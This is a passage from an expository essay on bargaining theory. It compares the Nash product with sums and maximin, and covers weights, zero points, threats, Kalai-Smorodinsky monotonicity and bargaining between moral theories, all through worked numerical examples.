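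Anbarci and Sun point out that even in that game, there is no reason for the probability of continuing to equal the factor that scales down Ann's proposal. They let the factor be a power of the probability, and each power leads to a product with different weights.

### Unequal weights

Without the symmetry axiom, the parties may have unequal weights, and the rule maximizes u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this weighted version in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, derived it from Nash's remaining axioms and showed where unequal weights could come from. Suppose Ann negotiates for herself and another person with the same preferences, while Ben negotiates only for himself. The symmetric product for the three of them is Ann's utility squared times Ben's utility. This ranks the options the same way as a weighted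 geometric mean with a weight of 2/3 for Ann's side and 1/3 for Ben's. If they are dividing a fixed amount, each side's share equals its weight.

Changing the weights shifts the outcome more gradually under the geometric rule than under the arithmetic rule. Suppose the options are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), with lotteries allowed, and the first party's weight rises from 50 to 80 percent. The arithmetic rule then selects the first party's favourite, which leaves the second party with nothing. The geometric rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of the first party's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise, which gives the parties expected utilities of 0.8 and about 0.47.

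Anbarci and Sun also found a shorter list of axioms that singles out each weighted version. One axiom uses a lottery whose winner gets their own way entirely, with each party's chance of winning equal to its weight. The geometric rule with those weights is the only rule that satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives and never leaves any party worse off than this lottery would. The lottery axiom is attractive if one thinks of a weight as a share of control, because the parties then give up their chances of total control only for something at least as good.

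A bargaining solution picks one agreement, but a public body may want to rank all its options, and its citizens may have no negotiation to leave. Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted the product to this case in 1979. They measured everyone's utility from an outcome that is among the worst imaginable for each person, instead of from the no-agreement outcome. They showed that conditions much like Nash's, including Pareto optimality, equal treatment of persons and a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, lead to ranking options by the product of these utilities. The argument for multiplying therefore doesn't depend on anyone's power to veto a deal, but the public body has to choose the zero point.

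### From the sum to the minimum

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a larger family, the power means:

Mₚ = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the mean approaches the geometric mean G as p approaches 0. This is because uᵖ is close to 1 + p log u when p is small, so the weighted sum in the brackets is close to 1 + p log G, and raising this to the power 1/p gives G in the limit. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smallest utility dominates the sum and the mean approaches the minimum. For utilities of (9, 1) with equal weights, the mean is 5 at p = 1, 4 at p = ½, 3 in the limit at 0, and 1.8 at p = −1, and it approaches 1 as p falls further.

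Moulin gives a reason to consider this family, at least when all parties have equal weights. He starts with a continuous ranking of the options that treats all parties alike and always counts a gain to one party as an improvement. If a party who is equally well off under two options has no influence on which ranks higher, the ranking must follow a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is some increasing function. If multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number also leaves the ranking unchanged, g must be a power or a logarithm. Finally, if moving utility from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, never makes things worse, p cannot be above 1. At p = 2, for example, (9, 1) would score about 6.4 and (5, 5) would score 5.

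These conditions still allow every p ≤ 1, including both the sum and the product. The geometric mean differs from the others in how it responds when only one party's units change. Compare option X, worth (1, 5), with option Y, worth (2, 3), and then multiply the first party's utilities by ten.

| Mean, with equal weights | X | Y | X, first party × 10 | Y, first party × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
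| p = ½ | 2.62 | 2.47 | 7.29 | 9.62 |
| Geometric (p → 0) | 2.24 | 2.45 | 7.07 | 7.75 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 1.67 | 2.4 | 6.67 | 5.22 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Every rule except the geometric one changes its ranking, because multiplying the first party's utilities by k multiplies the term w₁u₁ᵖ by kᵖ, which has the same effect as changing that party's weight. When p is positive, larger numbers give a party more influence, and when p is negative they give it less. The factor kᵖ stays at 1 for every k only in the limit at p = 0, so only the geometric ranking is unaffected by rescaling. The arithmetic rule therefore rewards exaggeration, while the minimum gives a party a reason to understate the intensity of its preferences.

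Moulin's shared radio, this time with five listeners and five stations, shows how much the three main rules can differ. Two of the listeners each like a single station that nobody else likes. The other three each like two of the remaining three stations, so any two of them have one station in common. Adding utilities gives all the airtime to the three shared stations. If they split it equally, the three flexible listeners hear something they like 2/3 of the time, and the other two never do. Maximizing the minimum utility gives everybody a station they like 2/7 of the time, so the flexible listeners gain nothing from liking more stations. Multiplying utilities gives each station 1/5 of the airtime, so the two listeners with rare tastes hear something they like 1/5 of the time and the other three 2/5.

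### The inequality behind the geometric rule

Step 2 of Nash's proof contains a fact that is useful well beyond the proof. Suppose u* is the point that the geometric rule picks, with every party above zero, and u is any other available point. Then

w₁(u₁/u₁*) + w₂(u₂/u₂*) + … + wₙ(uₙ/uₙ*) ≤ 1

Each fraction is a party's utility under the alternative divided by its utility at u*. The weighted average of these fractions is never more than one, so no move away from u* has a positive weighted average percentage change. With two parties of equal weight, if one would gain 30 percent from some alternative, the other would lose at least 30 percent.

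To derive this, consider a lottery that yields u with a small probability t and u* otherwise. Party i's expected utility is uᵢ* + t(uᵢ − uᵢ*). The logarithm of the geometric mean is the weighted sum of the logarithms of these utilities, and at t = 0 it changes at the rate

w₁(u₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + wₙ(uₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ*

Since the weights sum to one, this rate equals the left side of the inequality minus 1. The rate can't be positive, because then adding a small chance of u would raise the geometric mean above its maximum.

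Conversely, if some point u* satisfies the inequality against every available alternative u, then u* is the geometric optimum. By the inequality, the arithmetic mean of the ratios uᵢ/uᵢ* is at most one, and their geometric mean is never larger than their arithmetic mean. So the geometric mean of u is at most that of u*.

For Bill and Jack, moving from (12, 5) to (14, 4) would raise Bill's gain by 17 percent and cut Jack's by 20 percent. In the radio example, switching to either of the other two timetables produces an average percentage change of exactly zero. Under the timetable that maximizes the total, three listeners gain 67 percent each and two lose everything. Under the timetable that maximizes the minimum, two gain 43 percent each and three lose 29 percent each.

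The inequality depends on lotteries or some other way to compromise between the options. Suppose the only options are (4, 1) and (1, 4), and no mixing is possible. Both have a product of 4. Moving from (4, 1) to (1, 4) lowers the first party's utility by 75 percent and raises the second's by 300 percent, so the average change is far above zero and the inequality fails. With lotteries, the rule would pick an even chance of each, which gives expected utilities of (2.5, 2.5), and the inequality would hold.

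### Units in which the sum and the minimum agree

Garrabrant found that, for some choice of scaling factors, the same option maximizes both the sum and the minimum. To prove this, we can rescale each party's utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1 at the geometric optimum. By the inequality, the weighted arithmetic mean of the rescaled utilities is then at most 1 for any available option. The geometric optimum reaches 1, so it maximizes the weighted sum. The smallest utility in any option is at most the mean, so it is also at most 1. The geometric optimum reaches this limit too, so it also maximizes the minimum.

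In the three-option example with equal weights, the optimum is the compromise at (0.7, 0.7). Dividing each party's utilities by 0.7, its utility at the compromise, moves the compromise to (1, 1) and the two favourites to (1.43, 0) and (0, 1.43). The compromise has the highest mean (1 against 0.71) and the highest minimum (1 against 0). Multiplying the first party's utilities by ten beforehand would make no difference, because the division would cancel it.

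Garrabrant presents this as a way to reconcile the utilitarian and egalitarian answers from behind the veil of ignorance. Utilitarians need a probability of being each person, egalitarians need a zero point for each person, and both need scaling factors, which he considers the hardest of the three to find. He proposes choosing the scaling factors that let the two views agree.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the geometric rule than it seems. The scaling factors are calculated from the options, so a new option can change them. They don't measure whether Ann enjoys a holiday more than Ben does. A utilitarian who has independent evidence about that has no reason to discard it for units chosen to produce agreement. The result matters more to people without such evidence, since they need some choice of units, and these are the only ones in which the sum and an equal division coincide.

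An option can maximize both the sum and the minimum of utilities under some scaling without being the geometric optimum. Garrabrant corrected his uniqueness claim to reflect this after a reader questioned him. In his counterexample, three equally weighted people have utilities a, b and c. The first can have any utility up to 1, whatever the others get, and the other two must satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. The geometric optimum is a = 1 with b and c both about 0.71. But if we multiply the three people's utilities by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the option (1, 0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.1, 0.36, 0.64). No available option has a higher sum in these units, and none has a higher minimum, because the first person can never get more than 0.1.

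The first person's tiny units determine the minimum, so the split between the other two no longer affects it. Garrabrant fixes this by requiring that everyone end up with the same utility. If an option gives everyone 1 and maximizes the weighted sum, then every alternative has a weighted sum of at most 1. This is the same inequality as before, and its converse implies that the option is the geometric optimum. The utilities are then unique, although different actions may produce them.

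The connection is older than Garrabrant's post. According to Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, Lloyd Shapley used weights on individual utilities in 1969 to link Nash's solution to the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. To explore how such weights might arise in practice, Matveenko models players who first settle on a set of permissible weights according to their bargaining power.

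### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Most critics of Nash's axioms have objected to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery between them. The geometric rule gives each of them 0.75. Now suppose (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). For any utility Ann might receive, the most Ben can get is at least as high as before. If Ann gets 0.75, for instance, a lottery between (0, 1) and (1, 0.7) now gives Ben 0.775. But the geometric rule picks (1, 0.7), so Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

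Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed axioms that prevent this. They kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Monotonicity roughly means that if Ann's best possible utility stays the same and Ben can get at least as much as before at every level of Ann's utility, Ben must not lose. Again, only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. In the new situation, each could have gained at most 1, and the rule gives each about 0.77. Under this rule, Ben benefits slightly from the change.

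Compared with (1, 0.7), Ann loses 23 percent of her utility so that Ben can gain 10 percent. Whether that is fair depends on whether Ben is entitled to share in every improvement or only to a reasonable share of what is available.

The paradox also arises under rules other than Nash's. Moulin describes Jones and Smith, who mix cocktails from two liquors, A and B. Jones uses one part of A to two parts of B, and Smith uses two parts of A to one of B. With 12 units of each liquor, the symmetric solution gives each a utility of 8. If another 12 units of B arrive, the geometric rule gives Jones 12 and Smith 6, so Smith is worse off even though there is more liquor. The arithmetic rule gives Jones 24 and Smith nothing. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives Smith 6, and their axiom doesn't rule out his loss because the most that Jones could get has risen from 12 to 24. Only a rule that keeps the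 two utilities equal leaves Smith at 8, and it does so by wasting the extra liquor.

Nash defended his own axiom by arguing that if two rational people would agree on a certain bargain when many are possible, they should also be willing to agree beforehand not to pursue some of the others. Doing so narrows their options without removing the bargain they want, so it shouldn't change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule violates the axiom. Suppose the rule gives Ann and Ben a utility of 0.77 each, and they then rule out everything that would have given Ben more than 0.85. Their original bargain is still available, but Ben's best possible utility has fallen from 1 to 0.85, so the rule now gives Ann about 0.87 and Ben about 0.74.

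A critic can answer that this is how it should be. If the most Ben can hope for has fallen from 1 to 0.85, perhaps his claim has shrunk too. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti grants that the independence of irrelevant alternatives is hard to defend as a principle of fair arbitration. He replaces it with a much weaker idea of fairness from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, that an arbitrator shouldn't choose an option if another available one, with the two people's utilities swapped, would give both of them more.

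In one of Mariotti's examples, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule picks utilities of about (0.78, 0.69) when (0.725, 0.8) is available. Swapping the numbers in the second pair gives (0.8, 0.725), which is higher than the first pair in both places. If the units are comparable, picking the first pair is hard to justify to anyone impartial between the two people. The geometric rule can never lead to this choice, because swapping two numbers leaves their product unchanged, and a pair that is higher in both places has a higher product.

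Mariotti proved that the geometric rule is the only scale-invariant rule with this property. If a rule picks any point other than the geometric optimum, there is some choice of units in which swapping the two utilities at the geometric optimum gives a point that is higher in both places. In Ann and Ben's case, if we multiply Ben's utilities by 1.2, the equal division changes from (0.77, 0.77) to (0.77, 0.92), and the geometric optimum changes from (1, 0.7) to (1, 0.84). Swapping the utilities at the optimum gives (0.84, 1), which is higher than the equal division in both places.

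The argument assumes that comparisons of utility between people have a right answer which the arbitrator can't discover. An arbitrator who uses the geometric rule will then never violate the principle, whatever the true units are. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks that comparing Ann's utility with Ben's is meaningless, since swapping them would then be meaningless too. But such a person has less reason to want an arbitrator's idea of fairness, and can rely instead on Nash's argument about what two rational bargainers would agree to. Another advantage of Mariotti's theorem is that a version of it holds when the parties can't use lotteries.

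### Conditions for multiplying

Moulin gives an example that suits the geometric rule almost perfectly. Two companies share a shop, which they can arrange in three ways. The first arrangement brings sales of $60,000 to company A and $80,000 to company B, the second $50,000 and $110,000, and the third $30,000 and $150,000. The managers care only about their own sales, and accounting rules forbid them to pay each other, but they can divide the season between the arrangements. Each company's zero point is its lowest figure, which its manager could secure by letting the other manager choose the arrangement.

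Total sales are highest if the companies use the third arrangement all season, but that leaves company A at its minimum. Company B's larger size gives its manager no better claim to the shop, so total sales are a poor guide. The geometric rule gives the second arrangement seven-eighths of the season and the third the rest. Company A then sells $17,500 more than its minimum and company B $35,000 more. Each manager has a minimum that the other accepts, both can gain at the same time, they can split the season as finely as they like, and neither has to prove how much a sale matters to them.

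If the managers could pay each other, the conflict between adding and multiplying would partly disappear, because the sum would determine which arrangement they choose and the product would determine how they share the gain. Nash showed that when money is a good measure of both parties' utility and they can transfer it freely, his solution is to choose the deal with the largest total and split the gain equally. If we treat sales as money, the managers would use the third arrangement all season, for a total gain of $70,000, and company B would pay company A $35,000.

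The rule fails if some party can't gain from any option. Suppose a third company shares the shop and sells the same amount whatever the arrangement. Its gain is always zero, so every option has a geometric mean of zero and the rule ranks them all equally. The managers would have to leave that company out of the calculation, which is easy when it has nothing at stake but much harder when a party gains nothing because its demands conflict with everyone else's.

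Multiplying is also the wrong rule when the units are known and the stakes are the same for everyone. Moulin imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of several sinking boats. If one boat carries seven people and another three, a life in one counts as much as a life in the other, so the rescuer can add up the lives saved. Under the geometric rule, with each person's utility equal to their chance of survival, the rescuer would draw lots, with a 70 percent chance of going to the fuller boat. That saves 5.8 people on average. Going straight to the fuller boat saves seven, and Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to do so.

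## Setting the zero points and the weights

The two companies that shared a shop had obvious zero points, because each manager could secure a certain level of sales alone. Most groups have no obvious zero points, and the geometric rule can't be applied until someone sets them. In the earlier three-option example, adding 2 to one party's utilities changed the geometric rule's choice but not the arithmetic rule's, since every option's arithmetic mean rose equally. The geometric rule depends on ratios, and adding 2 turns a rise from 1 to 2, a doubling, into a rise from 3 to 4, an increase of only a third.

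Suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit of time in a studio. Ann's utility is her share x, and Ben's is 1 − x. If having no time counts as zero for both, the product x(1 − x) is highest when each gets 0.5. Now suppose Ann has a fallback, meaning something she gets if they reach no agreement, and it is worth 0.4 to her. If her zero point moves there, the product becomes (x − 0.4)(1 − x), which is highest at x = 0.7. Ann gets her 0.4 and half of the remaining 0.6. More generally, if Ann's fallback is a, Ben's is b and Ann's weight is w, then

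Ann's share = a + w(1 − a − b)

With equal weights, Ann gains 0.05 for every 0.1 she adds to her own fallback, and also for every 0.1 she takes off Ben's.

Ann could also get 0.7 with no fallback and a weight of 0.7. But if there were two units of time to divide, a fallback of 0.4 and equal weights would give her 1.2 units, or 60 percent, while a weight of 0.7 with no fallback would still give her 70 percent.

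### Distant zero points turn multiplying into adding

Let Ann's utility now be 3x and Ben's 1 − x, and add a constant c to both. The product (3x + c)(1 − x + c) is highest at

x = (3 + 2c)/6

Under the geometric rule, Ann's share is 0.5 when c is 0, 0.83 when c is 1, and the whole unit when c is 1.5 or more. The arithmetic rule gives her the whole unit whatever c is, because she gains three times as much from each moment as Ben loses, so the two rules agree once c reaches 1.5.

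Adding the same large constant c to every party's utility u makes the geometric rule behave almost like the arithmetic one, because log(c + u) is close to log c + u/c when c is much larger than u. The weighted sum of the logarithms is then close to a fixed number plus A/c, where A is the weighted arithmetic mean, so maximizing one nearly maximizes the other. If the constants differ, each party's weight is in effect divided by its own constant. For example, if Ann and Ben have equal weights, adding 1,000 to Ann's utilities and 2,000 to Ben's makes the rule behave almost like a sum in which Ann's gains count twice as much as Ben's. A party whose zero point is far below every available option therefore has little influence.

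The size of the constant needed depends on the options. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) gives an example in which the two rules' choices stay far apart. The parties can have (0, 1), (1, ε) or any lottery between them, for a tiny positive ε. If ε is 0.01, the arithmetic rule picks (1, 0.01) and the geometric rule picks about (0.505, 0.5). The totals are almost tied, at 1.01 and 1.005, so the constant has to reach 98 before the geometric rule also picks (1, 0.01).

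Garrabrant discusses an argument of this kind, which he calls "large caring". Someone might want to maximize the logarithm of the number of paperclips across all branches of a quantum multiverse, but be able to affect only one branch. The paperclips elsewhere add a huge constant to the total, so this person should maximize the expected number in their own branch. By the same reasoning, a small donor to a rich charity should take any bet with a positive expected return.

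His main reply is that the argument has each donor care about a large total but control only a small part of it. Suppose 10,000 donors have $1,000 each, all intended for one charity that has no other funds. Each can bet at even odds on an event with a 60 percent chance of happening. A donor who treats everyone else's money as fixed should bet the full $1,000. But if they all reason this way and bet on the same event, the charity has a 40 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Since their decisions are correlated, each should bet $200, the same fraction that a single Kelly bettor with $10 million would bet.

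Garrabrant concedes that the reply fails when the outcomes are independent. If each donor bets everything on a separate event, about 6,000 of them win, and the charity almost certainly ends up with about $12 million. He answers that case by saying that anyone who cares about the total across branches has already decided to add. Someone who took the geometric mean across branches would find no large constant.

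Garrabrant names other beliefs that he thinks draw people around LessWrong towards arithmetic aggregation. Those who expect the world to end soon see few bets ahead, so they have little reason to protect their wealth for the long run. Those who expect their most important project to fail are tempted by long shots. He answers that Kelly betting makes sense even for a single bet, and that people convinced of doom should hope they are wrong, and if they are, their gambles could do real damage. He also admits that his framework has gaps, including where the zero points come from.

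### Candidates for the zero point

In the example of Ann and Ben's holiday, the mountains were worth (1, 0) to them, the lake (0.1, 1), the city (0, 1), staying at home (0, 0) and the cruise (0, −1). If they have equal weights and can draw lots, the geometric rule always picks some lottery between the mountains and the lake, but the odds depend heavily on where the zero points are set.

| Zero point | Utilities at the zero point | Chance of mountains | Expected utilities |
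|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement: both stay at home | (0, 0) | 44% | (0.50, 0.56) |
| Status quo: the mountains every year | (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) |
| Each party's worst option | (0, −1) | 94% | (0.95, 0.06) |
| Each party's worst Pareto-optimal option | (0.1, 0) | 50% | (0.55, 0.50) |
| Random dictator: a coin decides who chooses | (0.55, 0.5) | 50% | (0.55, 0.50) |
| What each can do alone | (0.4, 0.2) | 57% | (0.61, 0.43) |

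If either person can call off a trip, staying at home is a natural zero point. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) argues that the zero point the geometric rule needs is easy to set, since anyone who can assign utilities to the available actions can also assign one to doing nothing. That is true when doing nothing is possible, but two parents who disagree about schools can't use it as their zero point, because their child has to go somewhere.

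The status quo is easy to identify, but using it as the zero point gives a veto to anyone who likes it. If Ann and Ben have always gone to the mountains, every change makes Ann worse off, so Ben keeps getting nothing.

Using each party's worst option as the zero point avoids the veto, but it lets options that nobody wants affect the result. Without the cruise, the chance of going to the mountains would be 44 percent, the same as when staying at home is the zero point. The cruise raises it to 94 percent, because Ben now appears well off anywhere on land. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest using each party's worst Pareto-optimal option instead. Only the mountains, the lake and lotteries between them are Pareto-optimal, so the cruise has no effect.

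Under a random dictator, each party's chance of deciding alone equals its weight. This requires no facts about what would happen without a deal, but it is ambiguous when a party has two favourites. The table assumes Ben would choose the lake. If he chose the city, which he likes just as much, the chance of mountains would be 47 percent.

*A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) describes a stranger result when the parties can pay each other. One option is worth 24 to the first party and nothing to the second, and the other is worth nothing to the first and 4 to the second. A random dictator gives them 12 and 2 on average. Choosing the first option adds 10 to the total, and the geometric rule splits this gain equally, giving them 17 and 7. The second party gets more than its favourite option is worth to it. That is reasonable as payment for giving up a right to an even chance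 of deciding, but odd if nobody had such a right.

Andrew Critch proposes basing each party's zero point on what it controls within its own borders. He points out that a fallback has a fixed value only if something protects it from the negotiation. A person who leaves the negotiation can go home, and social norms keep the other side from following. In the table, Ann could go to the mountains alone, which is worth 0.4 to her, and Ben could go to the lake alone, which is worth 0.2 to him. This method seems best for parties who have already settled what belongs to whom. Two states that both claim a province would have to settle the claim before they could calculate their zero points.

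### Options below zero

The geometric rule excludes options that put any party below its zero point, because the formula doesn't work for them. Losses of 3 and 4 multiply to 12, so the rule would rank them above two gains of 3, which multiply to 9. With unequal weights, the rule would raise negative numbers to fractional powers, which usually gives no real number. Treutlein includes this restriction in his definition of the Nash bargaining solution, and *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) assumes that every agreement gives all parties positive utility.

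The arithmetic rule has no such restriction, so it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal, as in Treutlein's example. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives this as the reason economists don't usually count maximizing the sum as a bargaining solution. But under the restriction, if every resident's zero point is the status quo, a town can't build a hospital that would raise one resident's taxes by a dollar and give that resident nothing in return. The town would have to compensate the resident or choose a lower zero point.

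### Threats

Because Ann gains when Ben's fallback falls, she has a reason to threaten him. Suppose both have a fallback of 0.3 in the studio, so each gets half the time. Ann then commits to wrecking Ben's equipment if the talks fail, which would leave her with 0.2 and him with nothing. Under the geometric rule, her share rises to 0.6. She gains without having to carry out the threat, which would hurt her too.

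In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his theory to cover threats. Each party chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the product rule then takes the outcome of those choices as its zero point. In a worked example from Egwald Web Services, a man and a woman disagree about whether to go to a ball game or the theatre. Each chooses the probabilities of attending either event if they fail to agree, to get the largest share of the eventual settlement. Finding the best threats means solving a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the studio, Ann's share depends on her fallback minus Ben's, so she wants to maximize that difference and he wants to minimize it. According to the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, several well-known solutions for larger groups also rest on games in which each coalition maximizes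 its own utility minus its opponents'.

Preparing threats can be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos study parties that invest in "guns", which improve their own fallbacks but leave less to divide. Suppose Ann and Ben start with no fallbacks, and either can spend 0.1 units of the shared time to gain a fallback of 0.2. If only Ann does so, she gets 0.55 and Ben gets 0.35. If both do, each gets 0.4. Each does better by spending the time, regardless of what the other does, but both would prefer that neither spent it.

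One reply is to forbid threats. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent the moral theories that a person finds plausible. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes a stipulation that these delegates should not blackmail each other, and an admission that nobody has fully specified what this rules out. Laws and police serve the same purpose among people. Another reply is that a party can remove the reason for threatening it by never giving in, though this works only if others believe it will hold firm.

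A less demanding option is to treat a fallback as a minimum without subtracting it. If Ann's fallback is 0.4 but her zero point stays at no studio time, she still gets 0.5, which already exceeds the minimum. She wouldn't get more if Ben lost his fallback of 0.3, either. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a rule that treats threats by coalitions in this way, although it still subtracts each party's own disagreement payoff. The drawback is that a strong fallback doesn't benefit a party unless it exceeds what the party would have received anyway.

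### Where the weights come from

Behind the veil of ignorance, the weights are the probabilities of being each person, and equal weights are the obvious choice for a fixed group. Garrabrant doubts that equal weights make sense in general, because some possible people may never exist. This suggests giving less weight to someone who is unlikely to be born, but it doesn't determine the exact probability.

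Weights can also represent bargaining power. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, describe this power as depending on what each party has at stake and what alternatives it has if there is no agreement. The geometric rule already accounts for a party's alternatives if the party's zero point is its fallback. Giving Ann extra weight because she can walk away would then count the same advantage twice. Extra weight makes more sense for an advantage that the fallback doesn't reflect, such as greater patience.

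Equal weights are simple and fit Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill, but someone has to decide what counts as one party. If Ann enters the studio negotiations both as herself and as a company she owns, she gets two-thirds, the same share as a two-person side in Kalai's example. With nine names she would get 90 percent. Extra names can also distort the arithmetic rule, where a single one can turn a tie into a complete victory.

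The remedy is to make the copies share the original weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that u^α × u^β = u^(α+β), so splitting one party into two identical ones then has no effect under the geometric rule, and the same is true of a sum. But this doesn't settle what to do if Ann has a twin with exactly her tastes. Behind the veil of ignorance, the twins get two-thirds of the weight, because one might turn out to be either of them. An agreement between two households that own the studio equally would leave the twins with half.

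### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces the same choice of zero points and weights, with the theories as the parties. The most popular approach is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number for how worthy of choice it is, and the person picks the option with the highest average, weighting each theory by how probable they think it is. This is the arithmetic rule, so it needs a common unit even for theories as different as utilitarianism and a theory of absolute rights.

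Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tried the geometric rule instead, with the same probabilities as weights. A person's moral theories have no option of leaving the bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore looked for a zero point that would give sensible advice. They considered each theory's worst outcome, a random dictator, and an independent point, such as doing nothing or doing what is best on non-moral grounds.

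Their most serious problem arises when someone makes several decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a fixed budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She thinks a utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory are equally probable. Her options have the following ratings under each theory.

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
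|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats this as one decision and uses each theory's worst Pareto-optimal outcome as its zero point, the geometric rule picks the option worth 9 to both. That option follows each theory on the issue where its stakes are highest. If she treats it as two decisions, the rule recommends tossing a coin for each, because the theories rank the options in opposite orders and neither decision includes a compromise. Each theory's expected score is then 0. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the better result either way, if the numbers in the table are in comparable units. Nobody can plan their whole life as a single decision, so a rule whose recommendations depend on how decisions are grouped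 is hard to use.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also question the kind of compromise the rule favours. James is torn between giving to the poor and giving to animals, and the good he does is proportional to what he spends. The geometric rule can recommend splitting his money, as many donors would like to do. But it ranks drawing lots for the whole sum, with matching probabilities, just as highly, and most of those donors probably wouldn't.

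The geometric rule is less prone to fanaticism, where a very improbable theory determines what to do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but there are so many of them that maximizing expected choiceworthiness could require her to devote her life to them. Under the geometric rule, multiplying all the values the insect theory assigns to her options by a billion doesn't change how those options rank.

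The choice of zero point can bring back fanaticism. Suppose Heiyau gives the insect theory a weight of 1 percent, and each theory assigns 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. With both zero points at 0, the rule gives the insect theory's preferred option a 1 percent chance. If the other theory's zero point is −99 or lower, the rule devotes all her effort to insects. The other theory then rates disagreement as so much worse than either option that its 99 percent weight no longer prevents this outcome.

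In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the geometric rule was worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the one that first rescales the theories' numbers to have the same spread. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend bargaining with a different zero point. Each theory is assigned a share of the person's resources equal to its probability, and the zero point is the outcome if there is no deal and each share is spent as its theory recommends. The geometric rule, now with equal weights, applies only to deals that improve on this outcome. The probabilities therefore enter through the zero point rather than the exponents.

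Suppose Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. No other division of her money is better under both theories, so she splits it in proportion to their probabilities. But if one theory favours fertility treatment and the other favours contraception, equal spending on both cancels out. She then spends everything on malaria nets, which are better than nothing under both theories. This approach also limits fanaticism in charitable giving, since a theory with a 1 percent probability determines the use of only 1 percent of the money unless another division is better under all the theories.

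When a choice can't be divided, theories need to be given something other than money. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of deciding alone, which it can trade away. In their example, a flooded mine has 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in the other, and blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it. A theory that values all animals equally favors saving the canaries, while one that values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe favors saving the giraffes. If each has an even chance of deciding, their expected scores are 15 and 7.5. Blocking neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which raises the scores to 18 and 9.

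 Both theories prefer that to the lottery, so they agree to it.

Sometimes no such deal exists. Suppose Jane gives 10 percent probability to a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 percent to a theory that forbids it. The lottery tickets then leave a 10 percent chance that she pushes him. The three authors disagree about whether that is acceptable. They offer an alternative in which Jane does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, so she does not push the man.

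One proposal for Jenny's problem is that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should choose the option worth 9 under both theories. This works when she knows about both decisions in advance. If she learns about the donation only after the first decision, it is too late to make a trade between the theories that covers both decisions.

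## Checking whom each rule protects

Once the zero points and weights are settled, we can work out how each rule affects particular people. Suppose ten people share a room. Six want to use it for music and four for chess, and they can't do both at once. Each person's utility is the fraction of time given to their preferred use. If music gets a fraction x, the sum of the utilities is 6x + 4(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. The product is x⁶(1 − x)⁴, which is highest at x = 0.6.

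| Rule | Music | Chess | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| Geometric | 60% | 40% | 5.2 |
| Maximize the minimum | 50% | 50% | 5 |

Each result reflects a different idea of fairness. The arithmetic rule gives every hour to the use that pleases the most people, which here means majority rule. The geometric rule's 60/40 split is proportional, as if each person controlled a tenth of the time. The 50/50 split gives every person the same utility, however many others share their taste. If nine people wanted music and one wanted chess, the rule behind that split would still divide the time equally, while the geometric rule would give music 90 percent.

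Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, point out that maximizing the minimum treats a group with identical tastes as a single person, so adding a seventh music lover would change nothing. They think this is acceptable when a club has to give all its members some important training, but not when a town is dividing a budget or a broadcaster is dividing its airtime.

### A guarantee for groups

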